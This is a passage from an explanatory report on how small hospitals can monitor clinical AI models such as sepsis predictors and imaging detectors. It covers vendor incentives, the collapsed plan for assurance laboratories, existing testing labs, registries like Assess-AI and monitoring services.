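A model on the vendor's cloud could avoid most of these delays, because the vendor can replace it for every customer at once. The 25-bed hospital would get a correction as soon as Michigan did. But a mistake would spread just as quickly, and a new version might need a threshold that nobody at the hospital had chosen. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 guidance paper, advises hospitals to keep their own record of the running version and to reassess a model when the version changes. Even a small hospital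 can easily keep this record if the vendor announces each change.

If a hospital can't train version 2 on its own data, version 2 may still be better than version 1. At the three Tufts hospitals, version 2 without local training ranked patients better than version 1 has in most outside tests. This evidence isn't conclusive because it compares results from different hospitals. The hospital should still run version 2 silently for a few months to set a threshold, but if it waits until it can do local training, it may never switch.

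### Reputation, liability and sales

Vendors have good reasons to look for faults in their models. The Michigan study brought Epic years of bad publicity, and one correction can prevent complaints from hundreds of customers. A vendor also needs customers to trust its next product.

Other incentives discourage vendors from looking for faults, or at least from announcing the ones they find. Evidence that a vendor knew about a fault could help an injured patient's lawyer, and competitors can use an announcement to win customers. Vendors also gain little from having more accurate models than their rivals if customers can't measure accuracy. The 25-bed hospital has never measured its model's sensitivity, and it would be unlikely to replace its entire EHR because of one bad model.

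In KLAS Research's *Epic AI*, a report on Epic's AI customers, a director said in February 2026 that the second year would cost much more than the first, so the models had to be demonstrably worthwhile. Epic therefore has more reason to show customers the benefits of its models before prices rise than to tell them how many alerts are false. Most of the 27 customers who answered a question about support said that Epic provided it, though gaps remained. That is too few answers to show whether hospitals without informatics staff are getting the help they need.

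Contracts affect these incentives too. EHR contracts are rarely public, but some have included "hold harmless" clauses, under which the vendor doesn't pay if an error in its software contributes to an injury. Vendors' public statements also assign responsibility to hospitals. In its reply to the Michigan study, reported by Tech Brew, Epic left validation and tuning to the hospital. According to CPSI's *DSI Security and Configuration* (2024), each customer site is responsible for activating the decision support it uses.

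Like vendors, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* says that hospital officials must tailor and validate AI software before using it and that staff must monitor it afterward, which requires significant investment. The paper on cardiovascular biomarkers would let vendors provide documentation and updates but leaves responsibility for oversight with the institution. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has drafted a *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis models, with a space for stating whether the developer or the hospital should monitor each measure. That space is blank for the risk ratio, one of the measures the framework recommends.

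It makes sense to give hospitals a role in monitoring, since only they know how their nurses respond to an alert and which laboratory changes are coming. Epic told Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals have access to its models and their documentation, but this access doesn't help a hospital where nobody can use it. Epic already assigns staff to each customer, so it presumably knows which customers have never run a validation. It could offer to run one for them, or at least tell their managers that no one has done it.

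### Faults that a vendor found first

Epic says that after investigating a possible risk, it publishes any significant findings to every organization using the model. If that works as described, the 25-bed hospital would learn of a fault found at Michigan without having to detect it. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the notices go to customers and Epic limits its detailed model documentation to them.

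No EHR vendor seems to have found and publicly announced that a model in use had become inaccurate before customers or researchers did. In the best-known cases, the first to notice were Michigan's nurses, who complained about the surge in alerts, and university researchers, who published the first model's low sensitivity. Vendors may have handled other cases privately, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that they don't find faults.

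It is unclear whether Epic built version 2 because it knew about weaknesses in version 1 or because it wanted to use newer methods. Epic told Becker's that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The company described the change as an improvement to its software, and in June 2021 it publicly defended version 1.

The closest thing to an example is Epic's advice to ignore version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Epic deserves credit for disclosing that weakness, but it found the problem in its own validation studies, so the case doesn't show that Epic can detect a model going wrong at a customer's hospital.

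Even a prompt notice helps only if it reaches someone who understands it. At the 25-bed hospital, it would probably go to the two IT staff, who look after the network and may not know that nurses rely on the model. The hospital could ask the vendor to copy the quality nurse on every notice about a clinical model. At the next support visit, the nurse could also ask which version is running, when it last changed, and whether any of its inputs have been blank.

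## Shared assurance laboratories and what they leave uncovered

An assurance laboratory is an outside organization that tests clinical models for many hospitals and reports the results. If one tested the sepsis model at the 25-bed hospital, the quality nurse could read a report instead of producing one, and the hospital would depend less on the vendor to look for faults in its own product.

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed a national network of these laboratories in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which *JAMA* published online in December 2023. By then, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance Networks*, researchers had published more than 200 recommendations for reporting how a model performs. But the United States had no public, nationwide service that applied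 them to models in use.

Central testing would spare small hospitals most of the technical work. One team could write the database queries and choose a definition of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals could use its results. The team would also have far more cases. With 10,000 sepsis cases, a laboratory could measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 1 percentage point, compared with about 21 percentage points for a hospital using its 21 cases from one year. Shah and colleagues intended the network to cover models that come with an EHR, including those that no regulator reviews, so the 25-bed hospital's model would have qualified.

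*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024) lists the network's tasks. John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, also co-wrote the *JAMA* article. Before installation, a laboratory would measure a model's accuracy and bias, break the results down by patient group and simulate what would happen if a hospital with limited staff acted on the output. Suppose a model flags 30 patients a night, five of whom have sepsis, but the nurses have time to examine only ten. If they examine the ten with the highest scores and only three of those have sepsis, the alerts for the other two patients with sepsis do no good. A simulation would reveal this before any patient was at risk.

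The laboratory would then study how clinicians use the model in practice and would keep monitoring its performance after installation. A national registry open to the public would hold the results. Laboratories could also help developers correct faults such as bias against one group of patients.

Shah and colleagues considered other arrangements, including government laboratories, commercial ones and a laboratory at each hospital. Halamka and Cerrato write that requiring each hospital to have its own laboratory would put smaller hospital systems at a distinct disadvantage, and that laboratories run by large AI developers would be ethically doubtful. The *JAMA* article recommended starting with a few laboratories that try different approaches.

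### The plan for 30 laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that drafted a testing framework for sepsis models, set out to build the network of assurance laboratories. In March 2024 its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 to open that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024). The laboratories would publish report cards that anyone could read, much as *Consumer Reports* does for cars and appliances.

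CHAI presented the laboratories partly as a way to help hospitals like the 25-bed one. Its *Building Trust in Health AI* explains that many rural clinics and poorer community health systems can't validate models themselves, and that a laboratory could do it for them. But CHAI planned to start by certifying laboratories that tested models before installation, and to leave monitoring until later.

The group finished draft certification rules in October 2024. The rules followed ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and required each laboratory to disclose conflicts of interest, use data of documented quality and protect developers' intellectual property. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs* reports that 32 sites were candidates and that Anderson promised the first two laboratories by the end of the year. Anderson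 admitted that CHAI hadn't worked out how poorer health systems could monitor models after installation, and said this part of the framework "deeply concerns me".

That same month, about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the laboratories would work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, they were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay for the testing and how hospitals with few resources would get the results. These were the most important questions for small hospitals, and CHAI abandoned the network without answering them.

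### The turn to governance companies

The plan collapsed in early 2025, though CHAI announced no change until that June. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that there was no single cause, but recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson called the laboratories a misstep and said that doctors and nurses most wanted "post-deployment monitoring," whereas CHAI had assumed they would most want testing before purchase.

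This explanation is plausible, since a test before purchase can't reveal a fault that arises afterward. But the example comes from a hospital with its own experts, who may already be able to test a model before the hospital buys it. A hospital with no analysts needs help before and after installation. Founding health systems such as Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins had pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, so the members it listened to most may not have been those that most needed laboratories.

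In June 2025 CHAI named Signal1, LensAI, ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum as "assurance resource providers". These companies sell software that helps a health system keep track of its own AI tools. A laboratory tests the model and reports the answer, but with this software someone at the hospital has to supply data and act on the results. Anderson called the difference one of "naming conventions", which understates it. In February 2026 CHAI asked the companies to stop describing themselves as certified while it turned the scheme into a broader partner program.

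CHAI has since worked on guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. One executive who had worked closely with the group told Fierce Healthcare that it had "thus far failed to deliver".

### Conflicts of interest and capture

Some critics feared that large companies would use the laboratories to hold back smaller competitors. Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI. Some of CHAI's leaders worked at Mayo Clinic, which had more than 200 AI deployments of its own, according to Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that Miller-Meeks and three other Republican members of Congress objected in late 2024 to fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete". For example, a startup might have to pay a medical center to test its heart failure model while the center was developing its own.

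Anderson answered that the laboratories would have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they tested, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. Anderson also said that CHAI was not a gatekeeper because the scheme was voluntary and had no regulatory power. That is fair as a legal point, but if hospitals came to expect a certificate, a small company could hardly do without one.

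Independent testing could also help small companies. Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, told Congress that if the FDA focused on how well models predict in representative data they haven't seen, its process would be simpler and new entrants would benefit. Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, which tests models this way, and so has an interest in the idea. Even so, a startup with an accurate model and no reputation probably has more to gain from an outside test than Google does.

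For hospitals, the more serious conflict is that the developer is usually the laboratory's customer. CHAI's rules for certified testers, set out in the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025), forbid payments tied to a particular result, undisclosed partnerships and the withholding of unfavorable data. But the developer specifies the test data, approves what the performance report will measure and decides whether to publish the report. A tester that breaks the conflict-of-interest rules gets a written warning for the first violation, loses its listing for three months for the second, and can apply again a year after the third.

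CHAI had earlier said that results would be public, but under the handbook, a developer whose model does badly can keep the report private. If ten companies had their models tested and the four with poor results withheld their reports, a hospital reading the registry would see only the six good models and couldn't tell whether any other model had failed or had never been tested.

### Intellectual property and public money

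Developers were also reluctant to hand their models to a university hospital that might copy them. CHAI's solution was confidential computing, in which the model runs on the patient records inside a sealed environment, so the developer never sees the records and the hospital never sees the model's code. This seems a good answer to the objection, but it also means that if the model performs badly, outsiders can measure the failure but may not be able to find its cause.

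The strongest criticism came in October 2025, when the federal health department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused CHAI of acting as a regulator on behalf of the large companies that funded it. Two Biden administration officials had sat on CHAI's board as nonvoting members until July 2024, while the department was developing plans for outside audits. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and Makary wrote that they would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" or any other regulatory model they couldn't hold accountable.

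The attack surprised Anderson, who said that CHAI had dealt with the government only at the government's request. Microsoft and Amazon left the group soon afterward. CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before the refusal, but the refusal ruled out the most obvious way to pay for tests that no developer wanted. A rural hospital with a margin below 1% is unlikely to commission its own tests, and a vendor has little reason to pay to test a model its customers already use.

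### The argument for repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a good result at other hospitals doesn't establish that a model is safe or useful at the next one. Researchers often choose outside data because it is available, not because it resembles data from the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. One or two such datasets can't represent every hospital, or the same hospital three years later. Better rules and more money wouldn't answer this scientific objection.

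The argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Lactate orders, for example, depend on a hospital's testing policy. Youssef and colleagues suggest that a model predicting readmissions should not work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between them. If it did, that would need explaining. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do after an alert, which no outside dataset can show.

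They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it in silent mode, adjust it to local patients, and repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use. Software companies routinely maintain their models this way. They write that even a small amount of local data can help with the adjustment.

Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote the paper and also worked on the *JAMA* proposal. The two positions are compatible if laboratories supplement local testing, as CHAI thought they should. "We need a mix of both," Anderson said in March 2024. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, agreed that hospitals need to validate AI where they use it, but told a conference that he knew of no US health system that could do so, Axios reports.

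*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that if regulators required local validation without paying for help, poorer hospitals couldn't comply and would have to do without AI. The paper also cites evidence that the same sepsis tool reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another, which supports Youssef's position.

Youssef and colleagues don't address the shortage of cases at small hospitals. The 25-bed hospital needs both the laboratory's large number of cases and results from its own patients, because neither can replace the other.

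### What a laboratory's report covers

A report is useful to a hospital only if someone has submitted the model the hospital uses, and under existing schemes developers decide whether to submit. A startup might want a favorable report to show buyers, but a company that already sells its model, such as an EHR vendor whose model runs at hundreds of hospitals, risks more than it gains. Michael Blum, who runs the testing company BeeKeeperAI, said that another validation of a product already on sale "could create waves", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

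A laboratory's results also depend partly on whose records it used. Dandelion Health's *Dandelion Releases Report on AI Bias and Health Equity* summarizes tests of models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warns that models trained on urban data often fail to generalize to rural settings. A test on nationally representative data can hide this failure. Suppose 20% of the sepsis patients in the test data are rural, and a model catches 85% of the urban cases but only 60% of the rural ones. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, which looks fine. A rural hospital needs the 60% figure, which the report will include only if the laboratory separated the two groups.

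The choice of laboratory matters for the same reason. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems. If each system were a laboratory, a vendor free to choose among them could truthfully advertise 0.92. Anderson foresaw this problem in 2024 and expected members to ask for standard methods. These would make the calculations comparable, but the laboratories would still be testing the model on different patients.

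A laboratory's result also applies to only one threshold, or to no particular threshold if the laboratory reports only the AUROC. The laboratory could easily solve this by publishing a table of results at many thresholds.

Data feeds are a harder problem. In CHAI's scheme, the medical center that holds the records prepares them to the developer's specification and attests that they match it. This is sensible, because otherwise the test would measure the quality of the data as well as the model. But it means the laboratory removes wrong units, blank inputs and late results before the test begins, and these are among the most common reasons models fail in daily use.

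Finally, test reports become outdated, but the handbook sets no date on which a result expires. It does require testers to record which version of a model they tested, and it has detailed penalties for a tester whose security certificate lapses. A laboratory could monitor the model after installation only if the hospital sent it scores, inputs and diagnoses, which the 25-bed hospital can't extract.

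### A model passes the test and fails at the hospital

In a hypothetical case, a company submits version 3.0 of a sepsis model to a laboratory run by two city medical centers. The test data contain 40,000 encounters, 1,200 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 40, the model flags 4,800 encounters, including 960 of the 1,200 with sepsis. Its sensitivity is therefore 80%, to within about 2 percentage points, and its PPV is 20%. The laboratory does everything correctly and publishes the results.

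A critical access hospital installs the model after its staff read the report. It has 5,000 encounters a year, 50 of them with sepsis, so sepsis is a third as common as in the test data. This difference alone lowers the PPV. If the model still catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags about 10% of everyone else, it produces 40 correct alerts and 490 false ones a year, for a PPV of 7.5%. A nurse who expected one alert in five to be right will find that about one in 13 is.

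The hospital also has problems that reduce the number of cases caught. Each row of the table adds one problem to those above it.

| Situation at the hospital | Sepsis cases caught, out of 50 | Could the laboratory have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same performance as in the test | 40 | |
| Half of sepsis patients come from nursing homes | 36 | Yes, by reporting this group separately |
| The installer sets the threshold at 55 | 27 | Yes, by reporting several thresholds |
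| Lactate arrives in the wrong units | 18 | No |

In the test data, only a tenth of sepsis patients came from nursing homes. The model caught 62% of them and 82% of the others, or 80% overall. At the hospital, where the two groups are equal in size, the same rates give 72%, or 36 of 50 patients. Nine of those 36 have scores that peak between 40 and 54, below the new threshold. Of the remaining 27, nine would have reached it only because of a high lactate, which the model now reads as low.

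The model's sensitivity at the hospital is 36%, less than half the published figure, even though the laboratory made no mistakes. In the second year, the vendor installs version 3.2, but the registry still shows the report on version 3.0, which is accurate only for the version the hospital no longer uses.

The report can still help someone who compares it with local cases, because it supplies the starting figure for sensitivity that small hospitals usually lack. Suppose the quality nurse checks confirmed cases in batches of ten, completing a batch roughly every ten weeks, and pauses the alerts if the model misses six or more. If the model caught 80% of cases, fewer than one batch in 100 would trigger a pause. If it caught 36%, about 73% of batches would. The nurse wouldn't know which of the three problems had caused the misses but would have good reason to call the vendor.

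A report could also do harm if managers took it as a reason not to check the model. Managers who know their model is untested may listen to a nurse who distrusts it, but they could more easily dismiss the complaint if they had a certificate on file from two respected medical centers.

### Laboratories that exist now

CHAI certified its first tester, BeeKeeperAI, in May 2025. BeeKeeperAI's software, EscrowAI, provides the sealed environment, and the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta supply the patient records. They began with models for chronic heart failure. The developer pays, and the price depends on the model's complexity, how much data it needs and for how long. At the launch no model was being tested or waiting to be tested, though Blum hoped to cover dozens of uses within three to six months.

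Fierce Healthcare noted that the partnership could not provide local validation. Anderson still argued that a central platform would include more rural health systems, because the technology and expertise would be in one place. The argument has some merit. EscrowAI can run a developer's model inside a hospital's own network, so in principle a rural hospital could have a model tested on its own patients without any records leaving the building. But according to CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI*, whoever holds the data must keep a catalog of it and attest that it meets the developer's specification, and the 25-bed hospital has nobody to do that. Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor in BeeKeeperAI, according to the same page.

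The American Heart Association, a medical charity, opened a laboratory with Dandelion Health in October 2025 for models that predict heart disease, stroke and related conditions. This laboratory comes closest to serving small hospitals. Dandelion can select patients from its records who resemble those of a particular hospital and test a model on them. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* describes this as a way to give smaller hospitals an idea of how a model would probably perform for them, though it is "not exactly local validation".

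In the invented example, Dandelion's method would have revealed the effect of the nursing home patients if someone had known to ask for them. It wouldn't have found the fault in the lactate feed, because its records come from other hospitals, which have their own feeds. The American Heart Association and Dandelion planned to add post-installation monitoring in 2026. The association's page for the laboratory, now called AI TORCH, describes evaluations for developers and webinars for health systems, but no monitoring service.

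The laboratory has produced at least one public result. In 2026 Ultromics announced the laboratory's findings on its software, which looks for a form of heart failure that doctors often miss on heart ultrasounds. Using past records, the laboratory estimated that the software could have identified patients with delayed diagnoses an average of 263 days earlier. It also projected 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years and up to $1.9 million in additional revenue for a health system.

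These are modelled projections of what earlier diagnosis might achieve, not observed outcomes. The announcement omits the software's sensitivity and positive predictive value, which a hospital would need to check whether the product was working. It discloses that the Heart Association's venture fund had invested in Ultromics, and says that the laboratory operates independently of the fund. That may well be true, but the investment is an awkward start for a scheme whose main selling point is independence.

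UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts opened its laboratory in April 2025 with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The state contributed $555,000 and private investors $137,000, according to the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative. Besides testing models on patient records, the laboratory watches clinicians and volunteers use the models in simulated care, so it can find out whether a nurse understands an alert, which BeeKeeperAI can't learn from its tests on stored records.

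The laboratory often uses data from the UMass Memorial hospitals in central Massachusetts. For a model that predicts heart complications in pregnancy, it assembled millions of electrocardiograms from racially diverse patients. Its leaders expected to work mainly on diagnostic tools, including ones for staff with less training. But Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works* reports that after nine months their attention had shifted toward note-writing, scheduling and other administrative uses.

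The laboratory gets part of its income from Red Cell Partners, an investment firm that pays it, at cost, to test products from the firm's portfolio companies. Adrian Zai, who co-leads the laboratory, said in Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan, Red Cell Partners Collaborate on AI Assurance* (2025) that one aim was to learn how quickly it must work to keep AI startups competitive. This testing is useful to startups and may improve their products before any hospital buys them, but it doesn't cover models that hospitals already use, such as a sepsis model that has been running since the EHR was new.

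Some large health systems have their own laboratories. Mayo Clinic tests both commercial models and its own, according to Halamka. Mount Sinai offers validation, simulated workflows and continuous monitoring. The NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, has recommended creating another laboratory with MITRE, but it would serve researchers who build AI rather than hospitals that use it.

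Several bodies began offering certification in late 2025, including the healthcare accreditor URAC and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. These programs let developers and hospitals show that their practices meet technical and ethical standards. A certificate can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding faults, but not that the lactate feed at a particular hospital is working.

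No laboratory seems to have published a test of a sepsis model supplied with an EHR, or to have named a critical access hospital that used its results. Dandelion's tailored tests are the most promising service for such a hospital, but the vendor has to order and pay for them, and usually does so to win a sale. A vendor might do that for a chain of 20 hospitals, but it has less reason to for a single 25-bed hospital, and there is no sale to win if the hospital already has the model.

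## Borrowing expertise from health systems, networks and registries

After the plan for a national network of laboratories collapsed, a hospital without informatics staff could still look for outside analysts to monitor its models. It could join a health system, rent a larger hospital's EHR, or seek advice from the Health AI Partnership, a network coordinated from Duke University's health system. It could also send results from its imaging AI to Assess-AI, a registry of the American College of Radiology (ACR), or buy monitoring software from a company such as Signal1.

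| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who looks at it | Who can switch the model off | Cost to the hospital | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health system membership | Parent system | Parent's analysts | Usually the parent | Usually no separate fee, but a loss of independence | Hospitals that a system will take on |
| Rented EHR | Host hospital | Host's analysts, if the contract covers it | Host, perhaps jointly with the hospital | Fees to the host | Hospitals that find a willing host |
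| Health AI Partnership | The hospital | Hospital staff, with outside mentors | The hospital | Donors funded the first group, but AI tools cost extra | Successful applicants (five in the first group) |
| Assess-AI | The hospital, with a de-identified copy at ACR | ACR's software, then hospital staff | The hospital | $1,500 to $12,500, plus $500 to register | Healthcare organizations that use imaging AI |
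| Monitoring company | Depends on the contract | Company's software, then hospital staff | The hospital | Depends on the contract | Hospitals that can pay and supply data |

The entries for health systems, rented EHRs and monitoring companies describe typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

### Large health systems and rented records

A parent system can offer a small hospital the most help, because its analysts can usually extract the hospital's data without asking anyone. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes how one large system, the University of Pennsylvania Health System, found a fault this way. It uses an algorithm to prompt cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences with patients likely to die soon. A routine check showed that during the pandemic the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting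 deaths. According to Ravi Parikh, who led the study, it had failed to prompt hundreds of conversations.

A careful parent health system also tests a model at each hospital before turning it on there. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) describes how Duke introduced a model that detects deteriorating patients at its main hospital in June 2025 and at Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026. Staff at a third hospital, Duke Regional, were still validating it. All three have far more than 25 beds, but a parent system could do the same for a critical access hospital. A model trained on patients from across Mass General Brigham's system performed well at the system's two critical access hospitals.

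A hospital that wants to stay independent can rent access to an EHR instead. Under Epic's Community Connect program, a health system extends its copy of Epic's EHR to other hospitals and clinics, which pay for access and support. The host's staff maintain the software and may choose the models and alert thresholds for everyone who shares it. The renting hospital's patients are in the host's database, so an analyst who already checks the sepsis model every month could include them with a small change to a query. But the contract may not require this, and the host's analysts may be busy with work for their own wards.

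Even a host that monitors the model diligently can miss a fault at a small tenant. Suppose the host has 29,000 encounters a month and the tenant has 1,000, and the model flags 21% of patients at both. If the tenant's temperature feed fails and the share flagged there falls to 12%, a control chart of the tenant's own figures would show the drop in the first month, as in the earlier example. On a chart of all 30,000 encounters, the share would fall only to 20.7%, within the control limits of 20.3% to 21.7%.

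A hospital that signs such a contract should therefore ask for a monthly count of its own flagged patients, and ask whether the host can turn off an alert at only one hospital. If the host can only turn it off everywhere, a complaint from a 25-bed hospital is unlikely to persuade the host to do so.

OCHIN, a nonprofit that provides Epic's EHR to community clinics, helps its members interpret Epic's data on how clinicians use note-writing assistants and understand the data's limitations (OCHIN, 2026). The measures help clinics judge whether an assistant saves time and reduces workload, but an assistant that quickly writes inaccurate notes might still look good.

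### Advice from assistance networks

The Health AI Partnership advises hospitals, but their own staff still do the work. Its first program ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and helped four federally supported community clinics and one community hospital, each adopting a particular AI tool for the first time. The tools included note-writing assistants, a sepsis model, a model that predicts missed appointments and a screening tool for diabetic eye disease.

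Ten other organizations provided mentors and specialist advice. North Country HealthCare, a clinic network in Arizona, could attend monthly office hours with Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, and a mentor from Kaiser Permanente checked on its progress, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that, by the end, three of the five sites had piloted their tools and the other two were preparing to. Participants had struggled to interpret vendors' figures and to judge how the tools performed in practice. Mentors helped them choose measures, collect baseline data and plan ongoing monitoring. The same help would be useful to the 25-bed hospital.

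In a survey after the program, 89% of the teams rated their knowledge of AI as medium or high. The Duke report doesn't mention anyone finding a fault in a model or changing a threshold, so it isn't clear whether the sites would notice a tool going wrong. An independent evaluation was under way, but its findings weren't available when Gulamali and colleagues described the program in October 2025.

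Gulamali's team, which includes people who run the partnership, recommends that each site have a project manager, an IT team, an analytics team, a clinical champion and a senior executive sponsor. The analytics team would evaluate the model and monitor it for drift. Outside organizations can fill some of these roles, but a hospital with two IT staff and a quality nurse would need them for most of the technical work.

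The program also takes on only five sites a year, so it would need 70 years to reach the roughly 350 critical access hospitals that don't monitor most of their predictive models or can't say whether they do. Gulamali and colleagues want public money to expand it, and point to the Regional Extension Centers that the federal government set up in 2010 to help small and rural practices adopt EHRs. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an EHR, compared with 58% of other practices, though those that signed up may have been keener to begin with. Unlike adopting an EHR, monitoring a model also has to continue after the advisers leave.

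Other networks are at an earlier stage. An abstract in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* describes Minnesota's MN-AIR Hub, which produces research and collects resources on safe AI use for healthcare organizations across the state, and has asked health system leaders what they need. Fierce Healthcare reports that CHAI and the national association of community health centers plan to write guidance for clinics, train clinic leaders and certify vendors that want to work with clinics. A clinic that follows this guidance would still need someone to extract its data.

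### Assess-AI and imaging models

Hospitals can check imaging AI more easily than a sepsis model, because a radiologist usually reads the same scan and records their findings. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand was fairly common. Ten interviewees weren't monitoring AI at all, mainly because their projects were at an early stage. The study recommends regional networks to support small hospitals.

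Assess-AI automates the comparison. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains the process, which for a brain scan would go roughly like this:

1. The AI product marks the scan as showing bleeding or not.
2. A radiologist reads the scan and writes a report.
3. Software at the hospital sends ACR the AI's result, the report, technical details of the scan and the patient's demographics. The hospital must first remove identifying information, except the date of the scan.
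4. A language model reads the report and answers whether the radiologist found bleeding.
5. The registry records whether the AI and the radiologist agreed.

The hospital can then compare its rate of disagreement with the national figure and with the rate at similar facilities, including other rural ones, which a small hospital can't do alone. The service covers at least twelve uses, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs, according to ACR (2026). It doesn't cover sepsis models or the other predictive models in an EHR.

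The lowest fee is $1,500, for a practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations. The fee seems to be annual, because ACR's *Interest Form* offers a free first year to organizations that enroll in ARCH-AI, its recognition program for facilities that use AI responsibly. This is cheaper than hiring someone, but the hospital has to install the software, check that the reports contain no names, and investigate the disagreements itself.

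ACR updates the national dashboard monthly, according to its *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so national comparisons may lag behind a sudden fault. A separate report on the data each facility has submitted updates continuously. A hospital that checked this report weekly could notice that its AI results had stopped arriving.

Large organizations seem to have joined ARCH-AI first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, an average of about 44 facilities each. Members must take part in the Assess-AI registry, which may also have other participants. ACR's 2026 announcement describes the registry's design but gives no examples of faults it has found.

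Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, examined 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices that used an Aidoc product to detect brain bleeds. The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others. A hospital whose only scanner was a Philips would have seen many false alarms but, without data from other sites, had no way to connect them with the scanner. The estimate is rough because radiologists checked only 200 cases, but it is specific enough for the vendor to investigate.

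Plans also exist for a registry that covers more than imaging. Sixteen health systems and Microsoft formed the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network, whose goals include a national registry of AI outcomes, according to the American Hospital Association. Its first members included Cleveland Clinic, Mass General Brigham and other large systems that already have analysts.

### Monitoring companies

Signal1 sells what its co-founder Mara Lederman calls an "AI management system". Lederman told Fierce Healthcare in September 2025 that health systems had added AI tools quickly without being able to see how well they worked, and that their existing processes wouldn't be enough as the number of tools grew from 50 to 100 and then 300. The software can produce reports on a customer's tools, including standard summaries in CHAI's format.

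The 25-bed hospital has a different problem. It has only a few models and nobody to read the reports. Before buying such a service, the hospital should ask whether the company's staff will check its figures and phone when something seems wrong, and who will build the connection to its EHR. If the hospital has to do both itself, the software won't help much.

The British company Newton's Tree makes FAMOS, a chest X-ray monitoring service. Luis and colleagues, some of whom are from the company, tested it at two hospital trusts. At one trust, the service marked 78 of 898 images as unusual. About 90% of these had a real image quality issue, most often a badly positioned patient, which a radiographer could correct without knowing anything about AI.

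The service also tracked how often staff accepted the AI's findings. Four readers at each trust reviewed X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the work, agreement stayed at around 72%. At the other, junior doctors fitted the reviews around their clinical duties. In the statistical model, their agreement rose from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session. The junior doctors may have learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it properly. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no correct answers to compare with. No individual reader's change was large enough to rule out chance.

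A small hospital with busy doctors on call probably resembles the second trust more than the first. Luis's team didn't test whether hospitals would act on the warnings, and left the costs and staffing needs to future studies.

Free software is another option for imaging. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that won't display a model's results to clinicians unless the model has a label stating its intended use, known failures and last validation date. They can rate each result, and a bad rating opens a short questionnaire asking why. A quality nurse could use those answers, but somebody has to install and maintain the platform inside the hospital.

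### Language models that check other models

Assess-AI relies on a language model to read radiologists' reports, which can also be misread. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, with 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used Viz.ai's detector for brain bleeds. Nine language models read each report and decided whether the radiologist had found a bleed.

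The team measured agreement with the detector on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.57 when all nine language models voted and 0.52 when GPT-4o was used alone, a statistically significant difference. The detector and the scans were the same in both cases, so a hospital that switched language models between two reviews could think its detector had drifted.

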